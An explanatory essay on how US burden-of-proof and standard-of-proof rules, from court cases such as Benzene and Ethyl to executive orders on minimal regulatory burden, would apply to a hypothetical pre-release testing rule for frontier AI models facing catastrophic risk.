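# Burden-of-Proof Rules in Regulation and Catastrophic AI Risk

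## Who has to prove what before a technology is restricted

Burden-of-proof rules in regulation determine who must show what before a government may restrict a product or activity, and who loses if the evidence falls short. These rules vary by field. In the United States, a company can sell most new consumer goods without prior approval, and an agency that objects must make the case against them. For a new drug, the company must make the case to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. Legislators and scholars disagree about which arrangement suits the most capable AI models, where the harm they fear is a catastrophe that has never happened.

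The side with the *burden of proof* must justify a restriction, or show that a product is safe, and loses if it fails to do so. Black's Law Dictionary, quoted in the New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, defines the burden partly by which side "loses when there is no evidence on a question" or when the answer is too hard to find. Lawyers have used the phrase for two different duties, producing some evidence and persuading the decision-maker, but only the duty to persuade determines who wins a tie.

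The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) depended on that difference. In hearings over benefits for sick and injured workers, the Labor Department followed a "true doubt" rule: if the evidence on each side was equally good, the worker won. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won black lung benefits under this rule. Six justices struck it down. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies work, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute says otherwise, and the justices read this as the burden of persuasion. A claimant with evenly balanced evidence therefore loses, so Ondecko's award could no longer rest on a tie.

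That provision covers formal, trial-like proceedings. Agencies write most of their rules through a less formal process of public notice and comment, so an agency's burden usually comes from the statute it relies on and from the judges who review its reasons.

The *default* is the outcome the law prescribes when nobody has met the burden of proof. By default, the miner received no payment, an ordinary consumer product can be sold, and a new drug cannot. American law also uses defaults of the last kind, though people often describe them as European and foreign to it. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that two of the most robust American regimes, the FDA's for medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's for reactors, start from a ban and lift it only once the regulator judges the technology safe enough.

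When the evidence is good, it hardly matters which side has the burden of proof. If decades of records show that a product injures one user in ten, an agency can prove danger and the maker cannot prove safety, so either rule leads to a restriction. If the records show no injuries, either rule allows the sale. Without records, neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden loses.

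### How strong the showing must be

The *standard of proof* is how strongly the party with the burden must prove its case. American courts use three standards. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for fraud, deportation and a few other matters.

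In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), Chief Justice Burger explained that the choice of a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. Texas wanted to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely because two psychiatrists had testified that he was probably dangerous. Burger thought preponderance of the evidence was too weak a standard, since a person should not share the risk of a mistake equally with the state when a mistake would hurt him far more. He thought the criminal standard was too strong, because the psychiatrists were predicting what a man might do, and he doubted that a state could ever prove such a prediction beyond a reasonable doubt. He chose the middle standard, clear and convincing evidence.

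Both parts of that reasoning apply to technology. A forecast of danger is harder to prove than a past act, and a standard set too high can block all protective measures, including warranted ones. When one mistake would do much more damage than the other, the standard should make that mistake less likely. In *Addington* this favoured the individual, who stood to lose his liberty, but it favours the regulator if the worse mistake is failing to prevent a disaster.

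Courts do not adjust the standard of proof freely, however. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor had to prove that its sales staff were exempt from overtime pay. The employees wanted the court to require clear and convincing evidence, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. That is the default standard in civil cases, and the Court departs from it when a statute or the Constitution requires more, or in rare cases when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as taking away citizenship.

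The employees' argument resembles one made in AI policy. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that many proposals to put the burden on AI developers share the reasoning that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and so should bear the risk of demonstrating compliance. This gives a legislature a reason to choose who carries the burden, but after *E.M.D. Sales* it looks like a poor reason for a court to raise the standard of proof when the statute doesn't specify one.

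### Two errors and a decision rule

A regulator who has to act before the evidence is complete can restrict something safe or permit something disastrous. The economist Talbot Page called these errors a false positive and a false negative in a 1978 analysis that the National Academies' *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* summarises. Page objected to policies that aim to avoid only one of these errors. He wanted regulators to balance the two, which requires knowing how probable each error is and how bad it would be.

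The best-known version of this balancing is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), which considered whether the owner of a sunken barge, the *Anna C*, shared the blame for its loss. A tug's crew had disturbed the moorings of a row of barges in New York Harbor. The barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller holed the *Anna C*. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the man who should have been aboard had left the previous afternoon. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (*P*), the gravity of the injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who doesn't take those precautions is at fault if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Hand didn't assign numbers to these variables, but held that it was fair to require someone aboard during daylight working hours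 in such a crowded harbour.

For a regulator the rule becomes: act when the probability of the harm, times the harm that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. Few regulations remove a danger entirely, so it helps to write the removed share separately. If *p* is the yearly chance of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *r* the fraction of that chance the regulation removes and *C* its yearly cost, then the regulation is worth having when

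*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

The same reasoning shows where a standard of proof ought to sit. Suppose a restriction wastes *C* if the product was safe, and permission loses *L* if it was dangerous. The expected losses are equal when the probability of danger is *C* / (*C* + *L*). If the two errors cost the same, that comes to one half, which is the civil courts' "more likely than not". If the disaster would cost 99 times as much as the restriction, it comes to one in a hundred. (Hand's version charges for the precaution whether or not the danger was real, which suits safety testing better, since somebody pays for the test either way. With *L* far above *C* the two versions nearly coincide.)

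Page drew much the same conclusion in words. He argued that where the possible harm is many times the benefit, a reasonable doubt about safety should be enough to treat a substance as hazardous. His examples were food colourings and the fluorocarbon propellants in spray cans, which people could easily give up or replace. As the National Academies note, this conclusion depends on one of the two errors being much more harmful than the other. It may therefore not apply to an AI model whose benefits would be hard to give up. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, warns more generally that a precaution against the worst case can also eliminate large benefits, which he calls potential "miracles".

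The effect of a standard of proof also depends heavily on what an agency has to prove. If it must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, it can never act against a one-in-a-thousand danger, however bad. It might meet the same standard if it only had to show that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe exists. Much of the argument over risk regulation is about which of these the law requires.

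Legal systems rarely apply the decision rule unmodified. The *least-burdensome test* also requires the agency to show that no lighter measure would reduce the risk enough. *Cost-benefit analysis* builds directly on the rule by comparing all of a regulation's expected benefits and costs, in money where possible. Under the *precautionary principle*, officials need to know less about *p*, because a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. *Premarket approval* shifts the burden of proof to the maker, which must show what the law requires before it may sell the product.

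### What makes catastrophic AI risk awkward

In recent US AI laws and bills, a *catastrophic risk* is roughly a risk that a frontier model will cause mass casualties or about $1 billion in damage, though each law sets its own threshold. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its day, and legislators often define it as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt 2024) describes how such harm might occur. People can repurpose drug-discovery software to design chemical weapons, and AI systems that control critical infrastructure can malfunction. A "black swan" is Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, extreme event that people find easy to explain only afterwards.

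Catastrophic AI risk is hard to fit into the rules above because a catastrophe would be rare and severe, and there is no track record from which to estimate its likelihood. These features can occur separately. Asteroid strikes are rare and severe, but astronomers can estimate their rate from craters and telescope surveys. A new food additive has no track record, but the harm it could do is limited.

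The chance of a catastrophe in any one year is probably low, but how low is disputed. A decade would most likely pass without one whether the annual chance were one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence of which figure is right, yet under the decision rule a precaution is worth a hundred times as much at the higher figure.

A large enough loss *L* can justify action even when its probability *p* is very small, so high severity helps the regulator's case in principle. But it also removes the usual way of correcting mistakes, which is to permit a product, watch what happens, and make whoever is responsible pay for the harm. The owner of the barge *Anna C* could pay its share of a lost cargo of flour. No company can compensate for damage far beyond its assets, and the prospect of being sued for more than it owns gives it little extra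 reason to be careful. Kolt similarly argues that the organisations that build AI systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society, and so have limited reason to install adequate safeguards.

Nobody has experience of AI catastrophes from which to measure how often they happen or how bad they get. Hand, by contrast, could look back over a century of decisions about unattended vessels, and everyone in the harbour knew that barges sometimes break loose. Economists since Frank Knight (1921) have distinguished *risk*, where people can put probabilities on the outcomes, from *uncertainty*, where they can name the outcomes but not the odds. Sunstein thinks AI may belong in the second category. He says the odds may be unknown because an event is unique, because its causes are too numerous to list in advance, or because it arises from parts of a system that interact in ways nobody can foresee.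 *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber 2022) makes a similar point about government practice. Cost-benefit analysis has well-developed techniques for harms whose probability analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence, but Farber lists runaway AI among the harms for which they cannot. He worries that officials will give such harms little weight in order to keep the analysis rigorous.

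Uncertainty comes in degrees, though. Sunstein calls it "bounded" when analysts can say only that a probability lies within a range, such as 1 to 10 percent, and that can be enough for a decision. How much this helps with AI depends largely on whether anyone can defend such bounds.

Waiting for better evidence is the obvious response, and sometimes the right one. The difficulty is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Waiting also means choosing the default. Federal guidance on regulatory analysis from 2003, which Sunstein quotes, suggests deferring a decision when data are lacking but acknowledges that delay has costs. Sunstein adds that an agency would ideally weigh those costs against the value of waiting, but that the lack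 of information that makes delay attractive will usually make this calculation impossible too.

### The testing rule

The tests are easier to compare when they all apply to the same regulation. The *testing rule* is a hypothetical US regulation that would require independent testing, before release, of every model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It would also let a federal agency delay a release. It would cost $200 million a year (*C*) and cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one fifth (*r*). The example gives no value for *p* because an official and a critic would disagree most about that number.

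The invented example is fairly close to real proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "release gate" in which companies first share the results of their own safety tests, and independent bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, later run tests too. Eventually, regulators could decide whether to authorise the release of potentially high-risk models. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, further safeguards or additional training.

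A regulation of this kind raises the question of burden twice. The agency must first justify the testing rule itself, and a real agency would need evidence for the one-fifth figure, which the example assumes. Then, for each model a developer submits, either the agency must show danger to delay the release, or the developer must show safety before releasing it. If the tests are inconclusive, the model can be released under the first rule but not the second.

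## Where minimal-burden rules come from and when they bind

An agency that wants to issue the testing rule must first find out which default applies to it. In American law, the default often comes from a *minimal-burden rule*, which is any legal rule or policy that favours the option that costs regulated parties least. The source of a minimal-burden rule matters more than its wording, because the source determines what happens to an agency that ignores the rule.

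Congress can write a minimal-burden rule into a statute and let courts enforce it, so that a company can sue and a judge can strike down a regulation that is more burdensome than necessary. The Consumer Product Safety Act contains such a rule, as the Toxic Substances Control Act did until 2016. A president can also issue an executive order instructing agencies to follow one. An agency head who disobeys may be fired, but a company usually has no right to sue over it. The White House can also announce that it favours light regulation, or recommend it to Congress. These statements are not legally binding, though officials who work for the president tend to follow them.

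Statutes outrank executive orders, and presidents usually acknowledge this by adding words such as "to the extent permitted by law". If Congress told an agency to require independent tests regardless of cost, an order could not make it choose something cheaper. An order also cannot give an agency power that Congress has withheld.

### The duties that apply to most agencies

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, remains the basic instruction on how agencies write important regulations. President Obama restated its main duties in a 2011 order (Federal Register, 2011). An agency may adopt a regulation "only upon a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs", and it must choose the regulation that puts "the least burden on society" while still meeting the agency's objectives.

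The words about objectives give the agency a good deal of discretion, because it picks an objective before looking for the cheapest way to reach it. Suppose it wants someone other than the developer to check each model before release. Requiring developers only to publish their own test results would cost less, but the agency need not choose that rule because it would not achieve the objective. If the agency only wanted the public to know more about the risks, the cheaper rule might be enough.

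The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, enforces the order. It reviews drafts of significant regulations and can return a draft to the agency if the analysis is unconvincing. Clinton's order gives private parties no right to sue, so a developer who thought the testing rule too burdensome could complain to OIRA but could not ask a court to enforce the order. The developer could still sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges reject a regulation when the agency's reasons are inadequate. Agencies that Congress made partly independent of the president, such as the Federal Trade Commission, used to be exempt from this review. President Trump ended most of that exemption in February 2025 with an order amending Clinton's (Federal Register, 2025).

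Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed in January 2025, requires an agency to identify "at least 10 existing regulations to be repealed" for each new regulation. The savings from the repeals must also more than offset the new regulation's costs. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes the ten-for-one requirement as an escalation of a policy from Trump's first term that required two repeals for each new regulation. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the order leaves Clinton's order in effect but in practice replaces the earlier order's comparison of benefits and costs.

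Before issuing the testing rule, for example, the agency would have to find more than $200 million a year in savings from at least ten older regulations. The required savings would be the same whether the tests prevented a catastrophe or achieved nothing, because the order counts only costs.

But the order exempts regulations issued for national security and homeland security purposes, among others, and requires the budget director to say when emergencies or other circumstances might justify a waiver (Federal Register, 2025). An agency that presented model testing as a defence against cyberattacks or biological weapons would have a reasonable claim to the exemption. White House officials would decide whether to accept the claim, since this order gives private parties no right to sue either. These officials may be applying the order less strictly than at first. According to the Competitive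 Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*, the emphasis on ten-for-one has tapered off, and recent White House announcements celebrate individual repeals and claimed savings without showing that agencies met the ratio.

Section 205 of the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 looks like a strict least-burdensome test. As reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995*, it requires an agency to consider a reasonable number of alternatives and select the "least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome alternative" that achieves the regulation's objectives. It applies to regulations that would cost the private sector, or state, local and tribal governments, at least $100 million in a year. Adjusted for inflation, that threshold is now a little under $200 million, so the testing rule would probably just cross it.

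The duty is much weaker than it looks, however. According to FindLaw's *Least burdensome option or explanation required*, the agency's head can choose a heavier alternative by publishing an explanation with the final regulation, and the duty doesn't apply where it is inconsistent with other law. The Act also doesn't cover independent regulatory agencies or regulations necessary for national security. Section 401 bars courts from striking down a regulation because the agency broke section 205. The only official check in section 205 was a report on agencies' compliance, which the budget director had to deliver to Congress within a year of March 1995. In practice, section 205 makes an agency explain its choice, but a developer could not win a case solely because the explanation was weak.

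### How minimal burden became AI policy

Trump applied the idea to AI in Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it US policy to sustain the country's AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". It mainly targeted state law. Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones and make the states that had them ineligible for some broadband funding. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws, and two presidential advisers had to draft a legislative recommendation for Congress. None of these provisions governs how a federal agency chooses between a heavy and a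 light regulation of its own. By its own terms, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Clinton's order calls for the least burden that achieves an objective. The December order calls for minimal burden while protecting children, copyright and communities and preventing censorship, but it sets no objective for catastrophic risk. A minimally burdensome standard for catastrophic risk could therefore be no standard at all, because doing nothing is always the least burdensome option when there is no objective to meet.

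The White House made its recommendation to Congress in March 2026, in the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". It also asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development at all, arguing that development is inherently interstate and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. Congress would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI. The framework comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk where it asks that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and have plans to mitigate any concerns.

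If Congress enacted all these recommendations, a state could not adopt the testing rule and no new federal agency could issue it. An existing agency still might, though the general preference for minimal burden would weigh against it. But the recommendations do not override any state law by themselves, and *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) describes them as nonbinding. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* calls them "thin on details".

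By then the White House was already under pressure to do more about the strongest models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the administration was preparing to become a gatekeeper for them, after models arrived that could find security flaws extraordinarily fast. One was Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from the public over safety concerns. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the draft order and, according to Fortune (2026), did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

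He signed a version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House 2026). Under the order, officials develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

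Section 3(c) then states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but points out that a mandatory system would need the benchmark. The clause is narrower than a ban. It prevents officials from treating the order as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop an agency from using power that a statute gives it, and section 5 leaves such powers intact. As another article in Just Security explains, Trump could not have created a licensing system without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one. The testing rule would also need a statute. Unless an existing one already allowed an agency to delay a release, Congress would have to pass a new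 one, which could set its own default.

On paper, then, a developer may release a model without showing the government anything, but the practice has been less clear. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations the government had vetted. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the framework's procedures, standards and definitions were still not public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, and argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". It was still not public when Conner (2026) examined it in mid-October in *The Many Open Questions*.

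One limited release doesn't establish a licensing system, but informal pressure can let officials delay a model without having to prove anything in public. An agency that delayed a model under the testing rule would have to give reasons that a court could review. Developers also can't easily show that they meet a standard they haven't seen.

Two later developments, both on 29 September 2026, did not change the legal default. Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day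 of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" allows for a stricter system but does not create one.

### The case for a light default, and the reply

Supporters of light regulation worry that because AI is a young technology, early rules will freeze its development. For example, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the testing rule's threshold of 10^26 operations will miss those models while still imposing tests on larger ones that may be harmless. Changing the threshold would take another round of public comment, or another Act of Congress if the number were in the statute. This is a good reason to let an agency adjust the threshold or to give the rule an expiry date, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because the dangerous models would then go untested too.

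Supporters also argue that conflicting state laws burden developers. An article in Lawfare counted about 1,000 pending AI bills, the vast majority in the states. A developer who sells one model nationwide might have to pass several states' tests or build to the strictest. According to the December order, this is especially hard on start-ups. In testimony to Congress, Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, urged legislators not to wait for courts to stop local AI mandates from reaching beyond state borders, but to do so themselves. His institute welcomed the March recommendations, and its *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* calls a "light-touch" federal framework essential.

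The problems caused by fifty sets of state rules are a reason to have one federal set, but that set could be strict. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress overrides state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place. If Congress overrode state laws on catastrophic risk without replacing them, it would end the conflict between them by removing their protections.

The argument about competition with China stopped the May draft. RANE made the same argument against the administration's own conduct, warning that limits on the release and export of frontier models could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. The argument's weight depends on the length of the delay. A review of up to 30 days would set a developer back, but probably much less than a year-long licensing process, and a catastrophe involving an American model would be unlikely to help the country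 compete.

These arguments all concern *C*, the cost of regulating. Much of the disagreement about frontier models is over *p*, the yearly chance of a catastrophe, which is on the other side of the decision rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. People have good reason to want the lightest rule available if they think *p* is negligible, but not if they think it is one in a hundred. Calling for minimal burden before anyone has estimated *p* means assuming that it is negligible, which is the point in dispute.

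Supporters can fairly answer that every default rests on an assumption, and that making developers prove safety assumes danger is likely enough to justify delaying harmless models. Neither default can therefore replace an argument about the size of the risk. Clinton's order at least requires that argument, since an agency must show that a regulation's benefits justify its costs and also look for the least burdensome way to reach its objective.

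The White House's change of course in spring 2026 gives supporters a better answer, because it suggests that officials who start with a light default will change policy when the evidence changes. But that evidence was unusually easy to get in time. A model's skill at finding security flaws shows up in tests before anyone misuses it, and Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back. If a danger became visible only after release, officials would have no chance to reconsider beforehand.

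For a measure like the testing rule, the default depends on who is acting and under what authority:

| Who is acting | Authority | Default when nobody has proved their case |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Its power to legislate; the March 2026 recommendations do not bind it | Existing law continues until Congress passes a statute, which can set any default the Constitution allows |
| A federal agency whose statute contains a least-burdensome test | That statute, which courts enforce | No restriction: the agency must show that lighter measures would not be enough |
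| A federal agency whose statute allows the rule but has no such test | The statute, plus Executive Orders 12866 and 14192 and, for most agencies, section 205 | No new rule: the agency must satisfy the White House, then defend its reasons if a company sues |
| A federal agency with no statute that allows the rule | None, since an executive order cannot supply the power | Developers may release the model |
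| Federal officials reviewing models under the June 2026 order | A voluntary framework | Developers may release the model, though officials may press them to wait |
| A state | Its own law, within constitutional limits | Whatever the state's law prescribes, unless Congress or a court displaces it |

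## Showing that a risk is large enough to regulate

Many health and safety statutes require an agency to make a *threshold finding* about a risk before it may regulate at all. If a court rejects that finding, it will also strike down the rule, however cheap or well designed the rule is. The testing rule's chances in court would depend heavily on the statute's wording. American courts have read some statutes to require proof of a significant risk and others to allow action on suspected danger, so the same evidence about AI could satisfy one kind of statute and fail the other.

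### Proving a significant risk

The leading decision on significant risk is *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), which lawyers call the Benzene case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. It had no direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 ppm. One study had found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers at two Ohio plants, where about 1.4 would have been expected, but the air in those plants had at times contained hundreds of ppm. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for carcinogens, which was to assume that no level was safe unless someone demonstrated one, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

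The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment", and Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality of four, reasoned that a safe workplace need not be risk-free. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk and that a change in practices could reduce it. Under its cancer policy, OSHA had skipped this step and made employers prove that a safe level existed. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had delegated too much of its power.

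Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing gasoline vapour containing 2 percent benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. The second risk is a million times larger than the first, and Stevens left the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

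OSHA might have won by using its opponents' figures. An industry witness had estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that rate would mean 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is much closer to Stevens's example of a significant risk than to his example of an insignificant one. But OSHA rejected the estimate without offering its own, and argued that it had to choose the most protective feasible limit. In 1987 it adopted the same 1 ppm limit, this time supporting it with estimates of the risk.

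In a passage that only two other justices joined, Stevens also set a standard of proof. OSHA had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. A significant risk could still be a small probability of harm. Stevens did not require scientific certainty. OSHA did not have to calculate an exact probability, and it could lean towards overprotection when interpreting data, so long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported its assumptions.

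Even so, a small difference in the evidence can decide the case under Stevens's test. Suppose an agency thinks that a technology carries either a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe or practically none. If it puts 60 percent on the dangerous possibility, it can find a significant risk. If it puts 40 percent on it, it can't, and so it can't regulate, although the overall yearly chance has fallen only from 6 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Under the decision rule *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, the same change would only reduce the expected benefit of acting by a third.

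Stevens's examples also concern the odds for one exposed person, which suits workplaces better than catastrophes. If AI had a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of killing 10,000 Americans, the expected toll over 45 years would be 4,500 deaths, 300 times the industry's estimate for benzene. But with a population of about 340 million, each person's risk over the whole period would be only about one in 75,000. A developer could call that insignificant compared with the gasoline example. The agency would need to argue that its statute lets it count total deaths as well as each person's odds.

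### Acting on suspected danger

In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers challenged a rule on leaded gasoline before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to regulations. The Clean Air Act then let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", and the EPA had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years. Nobody disputed that lead is toxic in high concentrations, and cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food, water and old paint, so scientists could not isolate the effect of exhaust fumes. The manufacturers argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm or at least show that harm was probable.

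The judges rejected both arguments by five votes to four. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it, so a statute about danger must allow action before any harm occurs. Elsewhere in the same Act, Congress had required an "adverse effect" on health. Wright read that phrase as requiring actual harm and took the difference in wording to be deliberate. He added that danger depends on both probability and severity, and that "a lesser risk of a greater harm" can be enough.

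Wright even called the required risk "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Taken literally, an agency may act once *p* × *L* passes some fixed amount. If a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion is just enough to justify action, so is a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. This test includes most of the benefit side of the decision rule, but not how much of the danger the regulation would remove (*r*) or what it would cost (*C*).

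He drew support from *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), in which another appeals court had borrowed from his dissent at an earlier stage of the *Ethyl* case. The Reserve Mining Company was dumping about 67,000 tons of waste rock a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. The waste contained fibres much like asbestos. Workers who inhaled asbestos dust had high rates of cancer, but nobody knew whether people who swallowed the fibres in water would too. The judges could not find that harm was more likely than not, but they still held that the dumping endangered health, relying on what they called "an acceptable but unproved medical theory".

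The weak proof did affect the remedy. The trial judge had ordered the plant to stop its discharges immediately. According to Resources' *Compromise on taconite*, the plant produced 12 percent of the country's iron ore, and the appeals court did not think a danger that was neither "imminent" nor "certain" justified the economic damage of a shutdown. The court instead gave the company time to move its dumping onshore. The EPA's lead rule also reduced lead gradually, which Wright counted in its favour. The same reasoning might let an agency require AI testing on modest evidence, but the agency would need more evidence to delay a model's release for a long time.

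*Ethyl* is also unusually helpful to regulators facing an unprecedented threat. The Ethyl Corporation had objected that plagues and storms are known to cause damage, whereas no community had experienced a disaster from lead emissions. Wright replied that a new kind of threat has no past disasters to learn from, and that Congress had wanted to spare the public such a disaster. The EPA could therefore rely on trends, "theoretical projections from imperfect data" and suspected links that nobody had fully substantiated, but it could not act on "hunches or wild guesses".

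The dissenters thought it had done nearly that. Judge Wilkey, joined by two colleagues, noted that scientists in several other government departments had criticised the EPA's health case, and accused the agency of relying on studies that fitted its hypothesis without explaining why it set aside those that didn't. Judge MacKinnon, dissenting separately, accepted that the statute was precautionary but wanted a danger with a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact". If one more judge had joined either dissent, the court would have struck down the lead rule. Wright had also given "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute. Federal courts have not owed agencies that deference since 2024.

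*Ethyl* and the Benzene case differ less than they first appear to. The EPA had interpreted "will endanger" to mean "a significant risk of harm", and Stevens later allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions where science was incomplete. The agencies' conduct differed at least as much as the statutes did. The EPA judged the size of a risk from poor data, while OSHA maintained that it didn't need to judge the size. An agency defending the testing rule would be wise to estimate the risk under either kind of statute, even if it could give only a wide range.

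### When a probability is too small to count

If the required probability keeps falling as the harm grows, a bad enough scenario could justify almost any regulation. Wright saw this problem and wrote in a footnote that the principle "must be confined to reasonable limits". He cited a 1975 decision in which the judges considered the worst class of nuclear reactor accident so unlikely that regulators needed to give it only minimal attention. He did not say what probability would be too low.

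Courts have dealt with the question mostly under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions but doesn't forbid harmful ones. In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) considered spent reactor fuel, which operators store in pools of water and which can catch fire if a pool loses its water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had decided that long-term storage would have no significant environmental effect, partly because it thought a fire was very unlikely.

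The court threw out the NRC's decision. Cane's *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (New York II)* explains that, among other gaps, the NRC had failed to examine the consequences of a pool fire. An agency may disregard the consequences of an event if its probability is "remote and speculative". Otherwise it has to consider probability and consequences together, even if the probability is low. The NRC redid its analysis and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new version, so the states that sued got a fuller study but didn't stop the storage.

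The NRC takes a similar approach to severe reactor accidents. As the D.C. Circuit (2026) describes it, the agency rates their environmental impact as "small" because their extremely low probability outweighs their possibly grave consequences. Environmental groups have challenged that rating. But the NRC can estimate the probability of an accident from engineering models of how reactors fail. An AI catastrophe could be speculative, because nobody has good grounds for estimating its probability, and still not be remote.

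For almost 40 years, a federal regulation (40 CFR 1502.22) set out what agencies had to do when they lacked information about a serious effect. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, adopted it in 1986 in place of a requirement to analyse the "worst case", which the Council had come to think encouraged endless speculation. An agency had to obtain the missing information unless the cost was exorbitant. If it couldn't, it had to disclose the gap, explain why the gap mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effect by methods that scientists generally accept. The regulation expressly covered effects with "catastrophic consequences, even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis had credible scientific support and was not pure conjecture.

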